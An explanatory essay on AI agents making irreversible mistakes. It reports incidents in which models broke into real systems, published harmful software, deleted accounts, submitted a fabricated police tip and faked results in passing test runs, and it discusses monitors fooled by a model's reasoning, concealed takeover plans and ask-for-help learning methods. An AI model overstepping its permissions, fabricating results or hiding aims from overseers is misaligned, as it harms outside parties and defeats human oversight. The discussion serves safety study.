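Everything an agent has learned before release serves as its prior for the situations it will meet afterward. Safety training is supposed to make that prior more cautious. In one type of exercise, developers take an ordinary task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

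In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes how one model missed some of this training. The company had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, and only one had done a few exercises of this type. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on safety tests, but within the range of variation the company had seen before. Anthropic chose it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

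Researchers later went back to a midpoint in the model's training and continued from there with a wider set of these exercises. They scored how far each version twisted evidence or rules to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version trained on the wider set. The test was small, but it suggests that developers can train caution into a model.

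It also suggests how caution gets lost. In evolution, carelessness gets animals killed. But a company choosing between two versions of a model hears quickly from people who find one too timid, while evidence that the other is reckless may take months to arrive.

### When practice habits met real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. It later found a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

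In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

A possible reason, according to the September assessment, is that many of the models' training environments really are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. If only one episode in 1,000 had involved real systems, a clue 100 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one would raise the odds that the setting is real from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9 percent. The model would still have reason to guess that it was in a simulation, just as the man who died in California had reason to trust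 a mushroom that looked like the ones he had eaten in Mexico.

But by the smoke detector principle, even a 9 percent chance that the setting is real is reason enough to stop if attacking a real company is more than about 10 times as bad as needlessly giving up an exercise, and it surely is. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise that chance to about 91 percent, and Mythos 5 had plenty of clues.

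So its training history can't be the whole explanation. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same clues one at a time, without the rest of the session, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When the researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the system was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It now describes the model's behavior as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and it found no single cause in the model's training.

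The other incidents went wrong in different ways:

- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off only about 5 percent of the time.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
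- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit. The command to quit didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between it went looking elsewhere and got into an outside system.

Opus 4.7 had the knowledge to recognize that it lacked permission to enter the company's system. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not. But when researchers replayed key moments without such questions, the model's reasoning raised ownership or permission only 1.5 percent of the time.

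Reminders also changed how often Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real system, which it did in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to about 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Like the new walkers who stepped off a drop despite hesitating, the model had a safeguard but didn't use it when it was needed.

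The Opus 4.6 incident is more a failure of the model's surroundings. A learner that wants to stop needs a way to stop, like the corridor outside Heaven and Hell, and the one in this model's instructions was broken. The model still shouldn't have entered someone else's system, but it had shown more caution than the other three.

The incidents were rare. The first three involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 that the company reviewed. When it widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity, it found no further cases as serious. The incidents were probably rare more because the conditions seldom came together than because the models were cautious. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 simulated exercises with no permitted solution. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent.

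Those percentages probably exaggerate the danger, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Such actions do no real harm in a simulation, but a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from reality shouldn't take them even when it believes it is in one.

### Real websites and the response

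In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company says had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier ones. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

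IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case. A made-up answer in a form reaches no one on a practice website, but on a real one it can waste a detective's time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic responded mainly by making its models' surroundings safer. By the end of August, it had introduced monitors that halt a training or test run if a model probes the limits of its isolated environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It had also introduced broader checks of sessions afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were also slowing some releases but not stopping. Southern's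 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

This is like putting a gate across the stairs. It makes sense, because the company thinks none of the four break-ins would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But isolation prevents harm only while an agent stays isolated, and customers want agents that can work on the real internet. Keeping all practice offline may also strengthen a model's tendency to treat whatever it meets as practice, unless developers train it to act as if the consequences might be real.

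The monitors also have weaknesses. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors, itself built on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### How often agents do things that cannot be undone

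Break-ins are too unusual to show how agents behave in everyday work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using 2,518 runs by agents from several companies on standard tests of programming, computer use and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run.

After a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5 percent of the time, and in 38.5 percent of cases they never detected the error. One wrong step also made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. These agents recovered far less often than those in the puzzle games described earlier, but the puzzle-game figures excluded every game that ended in failure.

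Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on their environment. Programming agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because they got feedback, such as error messages, that something was wrong. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice their mistakes, but they got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. Programming is therefore a fairly forgiving world for agents even without resets, which may be one reason they have done so well at it.

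An agent can pass a test while doing serious damage. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent built the project, so the run passed. In another passing run, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Rahman and colleagues report that other agents deleted data or corrupted systems in runs that passed.

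These examples don't show how often agents do things that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took using Claude, and found that 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. About 80 percent of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

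Even 0.8 percent of that sample is about 8,000 actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent

chance of taking at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents take none and some take a lot. Most of them also can't be irreversible mistakes in the sense used here. The study's own example is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which rarely ruins anyone's prospects.

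The figure also covers only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is often easy to undo. Claude itself labeled the actions one at a time, so it could have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together did something permanent. The figure may well rise as agents take on more work in medicine and finance.

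### How agents differ from human learners

A group of people usually includes both timid and reckless members, and the timid ones may survive a danger that kills the rest. Copies of one model vary much less. Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target in four separate runs. Copies don't always act alike, though. When researchers replayed one decision from the Mythos 5 incident, the model declined to go ahead about 23 percent of the time. But copies share the same tendencies, so if a situation leads a model astray four times out of five, it will mislead roughly 8,000 of every 10,000 copies that encounter it.

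Agents also act fast, and the effects can spread widely. The harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for less than an hour. A parent within arm's reach can catch a toddler, but a person supervising an agent may be looking at something else while it takes hundreds of actions. New users of Anthropic's programming agent let it work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users hadn't stopped watching, since they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. But interrupting helps only if the person notices the problem before the damage is permanent.

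In other ways, agents are better placed than people. If a forager dies, the companions have to work out why and then persuade everyone else. If developers find the cause of one copy's mistake and correct the model, every copy of the new version has the complete correction. Developers can also return a model to the moment before its mistake, change one detail, and see what it does, as many times as they like, which nobody could do with Burke and Wills.

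Newer Claude models behave better in such tests. In simulated tasks that they couldn't finish without probing the limits of their environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. These results show that training can make later models more cautious, but not that the models learned from the accidents. The company wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning until it analyzed the incidents, and it attributes the improvement in such reasoning to other changes in training.

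Learning from an accident also depends on somebody finding it. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search. Researchers found it in August, so nobody could learn from it for about seven months.

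## Whether small AI accidents will give warning of an irreversible one

Anthropic could study its models' break-ins because the damage was small and the company survived. If AI keeps failing in this way, people may learn how to prevent a disaster before any AI is capable of causing one. Some researchers expect this, but others think the failure that matters most will come without useful warning.

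### The case that only one attempt counts

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims that people intend. Yudkowsky had already put the central point bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

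1. Some future AI will be able to kill everyone or take control for good.
2. The worst failure, an AI turning on people, will show itself only once the AI has a real chance of succeeding.
3. What people learn from weaker systems won't carry over reliably to that situation.
4. So people can't learn to prevent this failure by trial and error. They have to get alignment right on the first attempt that counts.

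A supplement to the book, quoted in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to deciding whether to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. If Bob were first made mock dictator of a town, his good behavior there would show little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out.

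In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky claims that people won't learn enough from experiments on weaker AI. He complains that critics keep misreading this as a claim that the experiments are useless.

### Whether AI will get that much power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to at most 3.5 percent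 of working hours.

On this view, an AI has only the power that organizations give it, and they give it in small steps. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is.

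They leave out military AI and concede that a company whose AI controlled nearly every consumer device might do catastrophic damage before it went out of business. Their figures on adoption are also more than two years old.

The accidents of 2026 point to a bigger gap in the argument. Slow adoption protects people much less from an AI that can break into systems by itself than from one that has to wait for permission. Nobody had decided to trust Claude with the systems it broke into during its exercises. In July, OpenAI's models also inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These accidents were far smaller than what the first premise describes, so they don't show that it is true, but they do weaken one reason for thinking it false.

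### Whether a dangerous AI would give itself away

Developers often defend gradual release as a way to learn. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems gives society time to adapt and shows the company what goes wrong. OpenAI also sometimes releases a single system in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI said it would initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

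An alignment researcher in the *Non-review* discussion uses this to dispute the second premise. There will be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last and each with a slightly bigger job, from intern to manager to mayor. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks people would much more likely see a series of growing failures. If disaster still followed, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

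The pessimists reply that a capable AI wouldn't reveal its plans by trying something that was bound to fail. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

How much such a test shows depends on how often thieves slip up. Suppose that half of all borrowers are thieves, and that one borrower has paid back 100 small loans in a row. If thieves steal a small loan 10 percent of the time, only about one thief in 38,000 would get this far, so the borrower is almost certainly honest. If they do it 1 percent of the time, about 37 percent of thieves would get this far, and the chance that the borrower is honest is only

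1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 73 percent

If thieves never steal small sums, the 100 loans are no evidence of honesty. The researcher is in effect assuming that a badly aligned AI would misbehave even when little was at stake, at least at first, while Yudkowsky assumes that the AI that matters would wait until much more was at stake.

Even a cautious AI may have a reason to act early. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over now. If it expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, it gains nothing by waiting, so it might as well try. There is a 90 percent chance that the attempt would fail and give people an unmistakable warning, and a 10 percent chance that they would lose everything. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have more reason to wait, so it matters whether different models would cooperate with each other.

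*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that nothing could count as evidence against the pessimists. The objection has some force, because a pessimist can treat bad behavior as a warning and good behavior as deception. When someone in the *Non-review* discussion asked what evidence would change the pessimists' expectations, one participant answered that models would have to fail almost none of their safety tests. Another warned that researchers who try to drive failures to zero will mistake a falling rate for progress. Both points are reasonable, but together they leave it unclear what behavior would count as evidence that a model is safe.

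### How much carries over from weaker systems

Yudkowsky defends the third premise with examples from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

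Being able to send corrections later doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update.

Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon. They practice where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough for the lessons to apply.

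Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book, that NASA could do this because its engineers understood what they had built. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, the engineers identified worn wiring near a leaky coolant line as the probable cause and worked out how the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, its developers just retrain it until the behavior becomes rare. That is no longer quite fair, since Anthropic replayed its models' break-ins, changing one detail at a time, and found which reminders would have stopped them, though it did not find the underlying fault that caused them.

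Narayanan and Kapoor give an example that supports both sides. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Yudkowsky would expect good test results to fail to carry over to real use like this, but people discovered the problem once the tool was in use and could correct it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

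Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that there will be several dangerous attempts. Each new level of capability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and people can reduce it by working with the systems they already have. Suppose there are five such levels, each with a 10 percent risk. Humanity's chance of getting through all five is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

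If the lessons from each level halve the risk at the next, the chance rises to about 82 percent. But if greater capability also doubles the risk at each new level, the two effects cancel and the chance is 59 percent again. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about these quantities, and nobody has measured them.

This is also why the argument can't by itself justify near-certainty of disaster. Having only one attempt makes failure worse, but the likelihood of failure depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats an AI takeover as plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 percent likely.

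### What people lose by forbidding trials

If trial and error can't work, the obvious remedy is to stop the trials, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more advanced AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that stopping trials is dangerous too. He thought that taking risks makes life safer in the long run, because people who put up with small dangers learn how to deal with bigger ones. A rule that nobody may try anything until it has been shown to be safe prevents some accidents, but it also prevents people from finding out what is safe. He therefore usually preferred resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape, to trying to prevent every harm in advance.

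Wildavsky held to this even after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote a few days later, he said the accident showed that risk is part of life. AEI (2024), an American think tank, used his book to argue against a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. It argued that a government committee couldn't know the right safety measures in advance.

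But Wildavsky made an exception for errors that people can't recover from. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate such dangers instead of just reacting to them. He would therefore have agreed with Yudkowsky that some trials are too dangerous, though he might not have counted AI among them.

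Narayanan and Kapoor also favor resilience. They want better defenses for computer networks and other infrastructure, early-warning systems, and rules that require companies to report accidents. All of these would help even if the pessimists were right. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because everyone would then depend on those few. They acknowledge that if superintelligent AI turned out to be possible, one of their proposals, letting anyone download powerful models, could make it harder to control. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so this form of resilience would be irreversible if it proved to be a mistake.

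### What industry learned about small accidents

Engineers and safety inspectors have argued for almost a century about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would make large ones proportionally rarer.

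Critics have disputed both the numbers and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, reported that nobody could find the records behind Heinrich's estimate. He also pointed to insurance data in which small claims for workplace injuries had fallen much faster than large ones. Heinrich's estimate was for accidents of the same kind. If 330 people trip on the same loose stair, most will catch themselves, some will get bruises and one may break a hip. Repairing the stair prevents all three outcomes, but it doesn't prevent a serious accident with a different cause, such as a faulty boiler.

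Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, all from slips and cuts, and an explosion every 25 years on average, caused by badly maintained equipment. Handrails and gloves might reduce the minor injuries to 20 a year. The refinery would look five times as safe, but an explosion would be just as likely.

Something very similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. A gauge wrongly showed that the level was falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured out of a stack that was open to the air, and the vapor exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given managers a misleading picture of its safety, because that rate measured things like falls and strained backs, which have little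 to do with the risk of a tower overflowing.

The refinery had also had relevant warnings. According to the board, the same stack had seriously released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and the liquid had risen too high during most start-ups of the tower. None of the eight releases had led to a disaster, and BP hadn't properly investigated them.

Small accidents therefore warn of a large one only when they share its causes. Even then, somebody has to notice the connection and act on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would. They note that COVID-19 might have started with a laboratory leak, yet governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

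### Which causes would carry over

An AI company's equivalent of a low injury rate might be a chatbot that is rarely rude or wrong about facts. That is worth having, but it is weak evidence of what an agent will do when something blocks its way. The 2026 break-ins are more like the releases from the stack, and some of their causes would apply more than others to a more capable system.

The setup errors would carry over directly to more capable AI. People will go on making mistakes when they isolate an AI, and a more capable one could do more with the same gap. The models' habit of finding excuses to finish a task would probably carry over too, as long as training rewards success more reliably than it penalizes harm. The weakness of a monitor that believed a model's own account of its actions would probably also remain, and a more persuasive model might exploit it more often. Small accidents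 of these kinds are useful warnings, and developers can test whether their remedies work.

Some accidents happen because a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, as when Mythos 5 published harmful software. More capable models should get better at telling the two apart, which would prevent such accidents. But a model that always knows when it is being tested could also behave well only in tests, so the tests may become less trustworthy as these accidents disappear.

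The break-ins provide the least evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's main fear, an AI that conceals its aims until it can act on them. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a model was waiting for a better opportunity. But just as a refinery's record on back strains can't show that its towers are sound, these cases can't show that a future model wouldn't wait.

A reckless agent with enough access could also cause an irreversible disaster without any hidden plan, while trying to finish an ordinary task. The accidents of 2026 do give warning of that. The pessimistic argument is strongest for deliberate deception and weaker for recklessness, which people have already seen at small scale and can study.

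### Acting before the accident

People sometimes take precautions before an accident happens. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

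Withholding the methods makes sense because the companies can still publish them later if that turns out to be safe, but they can't take back an attack once thousands of people have copied it. Anthropic did publish in July, when the danger was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

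This foresight depended on trial and error, the kind of learning Wildavsky favoured. The companies found the weaknesses by letting their models attack cryptography under controlled conditions, and they defend such testing by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

Secrecy may protect people only for a while, since other laboratories could find the same weaknesses. The companies therefore support a faster move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect, and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

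They also had an easier problem than the one Yudkowsky describes. Everyone understands what happens when an attacker can break a code, and the replacement was ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different danger, quantum computers. Nobody has a tested replacement for an AI that turns out to have the wrong aims.

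## Learning methods that ask for help or keep actions reversible

When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their attacks on cryptography, they knew that publishing would be permanent, but a learning machine often can't tell which of its actions are permanent until it has taken them. Researchers have mainly tried having the learner ask somebody who knows better or stick to actions it can probably undo.

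### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe a learner that asks a mentor when its situation is unfamiliar and otherwise acts by itself. Suppose it controls a delivery robot that keeps coming to streams, where it must either wade across or take a long way around. The state is a single number, the depth of the water, and the mentor is an experienced porter. At each stream, the robot goes through these steps:

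1. A default learner, which is a program that tries to predict the porter's choices, suggests an action, such as wading.
2. The robot searches its record of earlier questions for the nearest depth at which the porter chose to wade.
3. If no such depth is close enough, the robot asks the porter, does what the porter would do, and adds the case to its record.
4. If there is one close enough, the robot follows the suggestion.
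5. At random moments, the robot also asks about streams that look familiar. It uses these answers only to improve the default learner.

If "close enough" means within 2 centimeters and the porter has waded through water 30 centimeters deep, the robot will wade through 31 centimeters by itself but ask about 38.

It will still make some mistakes. Perhaps the porter wades through anything up to 40 centimeters and goes around anything deeper. A robot that has seen the porter wade at 39 may then wade at 41. This matters little if wading at 41 centimeters is only slightly riskier than at 39. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. It says that copying what the mentor did in a similar state adds a risk of at most

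L × distance between the two states

where L is a constant for how quickly risks can change. The robot's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the porter's, is then at most

L × familiarity threshold × number of mistakes by the default learner

For a million streams, with depths scaled from 0 to 1 and L equal to 1, the algorithm uses a threshold of 0.001. It asks about 32,000 random questions, which limit the default learner's mistakes to roughly 32, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total extra risk is about 0.001 × 32, or 3 percent. If the robot plans for more streams, it uses a stricter threshold and asks a smaller share of the time, and the total extra risk shrinks towards zero.

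A robot has to make deliveries as well as avoid catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues prove that their learner also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. The robot never uses information about which outcomes are catastrophic, so the safety guarantee applies to any set of outcomes, and the robot is hardly more likely than the porter to end up in that set. It must therefore end up in much the same situations as the porter and get about as much reward. Over T steps, its regret, meaning how much less reward it gets than the porter, is at most about T times the extra risk.

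### How the guarantee weakens

The full theorem says that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. But it gets very close to 1 when n is large.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Exponent | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed to bring the average down to 0.1 |
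|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

A learner can earn at most 1 point per step. With ten dimensions, the theorem allows it to lose more than half of the possible points over a million steps and to ask for help on more than half of those steps. Real inputs can have many more dimensions, since a single camera image contains far more than 100 numbers.

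These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real learner could do much better. The slow rate is due less to danger than to the number of dimensions. As Plaut and colleagues note, a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of dissimilar situations, and this learner starts out knowing none of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting it with a set of examples, which would be a kind of prior.

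### What the learner has to assume

The theorem needs no resets and no prior knowledge of the surroundings. The learner doesn't have to see its rewards, and the mentor doesn't have to be especially good. But it does need all of the following:

- **A mentor who is always there.** The mentor answers before the learner has to act, and would always do the same thing in the same state.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy belongs to a family of policies that the learner knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn. Unless the family passes a particularly strict test of simplicity, new states must also contain some randomness, so that they can't be exactly the ones most likely to mislead the learner.
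- **Gradual risks.** Advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one.
- **Perfect recognition.** The learner sees everything relevant about its state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones.
- **Limited variety.** The learner has a finite number of actions, and its states don't spread out so far that it keeps meeting unfamiliar ones.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case a learner must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To avoid both outcomes, the learner also needs risks to change gradually. If the robot's motor floods at exactly 40 centimeters, the porter's success at 39 would wrongly suggest that 41 is safe.

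Plaut and colleagues would answer that 39 and 41 centimeters aren't really similar for this robot, and that a good description of the state would place them far apart. The learner needs only a reliable way to tell how familiar a state is, not the description itself. Even that is hard to provide, and they call detecting unfamiliar situations a major open problem. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

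### Asking an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning doesn't need a measure of similarity. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones, and for a while follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether all the remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor would sometimes take that action. If they don't, the learner lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

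This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so anything the advisor might do is safe. The advisor must also have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. An advisor who chose at random among the safe actions would meet both conditions, so the learner could become excellent at a job that its advisor does badly. Plaut and colleagues' learner, by contrast, is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

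Kosoy measures time by a planning horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows as H^(3/4), and the number of times the learner hands control to the advisor grows as H^(1/4). With a horizon of 10,000 steps, and ignoring constants, the learner would lose about a tenth of the reward it could have earned and hand over control about ten times.

The constants are large, however. One of them grows as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies the limit on regret by 1,000. To make up for that, the horizon would have to be a trillion times longer. The true description of the world must also be among the hypotheses, which is a strong assumption when there are so few.

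### Asking when there is much to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, decides when to ask a mentor for help based on how much it expects to learn. It assigns probabilities to every computable world and to a range of policies the mentor might have, then estimates how much those probabilities would change if the mentor took over for a while. The bigger the expected change, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. Otherwise, it does whatever it currently thinks best.

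Mentee's starting beliefs leave it only a finite amount to learn. If it kept handing over control with the same probability forever, it would learn an infinite amount, so the probability must fall towards zero. By then it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately and would notice if its own policy were worse, so in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. In Cohen and colleagues' grid of traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than the mentor did.

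Its guarantee is weaker than the other two. Like asymptotic optimality, it covers only how well Mentee does from its current position, even if that position is a trap. Cohen and colleagues say they don't guarantee the agent's safety overall. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor is, but Mentee could still destroy itself while doing something it wrongly believed to be good.

Mentee can also be in danger when it expects to learn little. If it is confident that a bridge will hold, it expects to learn almost nothing by asking, so it will probably cross, even if the bridge is rotten.

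### A supervisor who steps in unasked

A person can also watch the learner and block dangerous actions, so the learner doesn't have to recognize when it needs help. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans describes a 2017 experiment with Atari games. A person watched an agent play for about four hours and blocked every move that counted as a catastrophe, such as entering a forbidden part of the screen in Pong. A program then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision.

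The program prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and most of them in Road Runner. Another agent lost points for catastrophes, but nothing blocked it from causing them. It learned Pong just as quickly, but it caused hundreds of catastrophes and never stopped completely, probably because it gradually forgot to avoid them once they became rare.

Supervision takes much more time when disasters are rare. In Pong, the program needed 120 examples of catastrophes, one turned up in about every 166 frames, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame:

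120 × 166 × 0.8 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

If only one frame in 100,000 had shown a catastrophe, the same lesson would have taken about 110 days of nonstop watching. The supervisor also has to act while the catastrophe can still be prevented. Braking won't help once a speeding truck has started to slide on an icy road, so Evans suggests blocking actions well before they become dangerous.

### Going only where there is a way back

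Some methods need no mentor, such as one that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012. Their learner explores only where it can probably return to its starting point. The designer chooses a safety level, such as 98 percent, and the learner may follow a plan only if it would have at least that chance of returning whenever somebody called it back.

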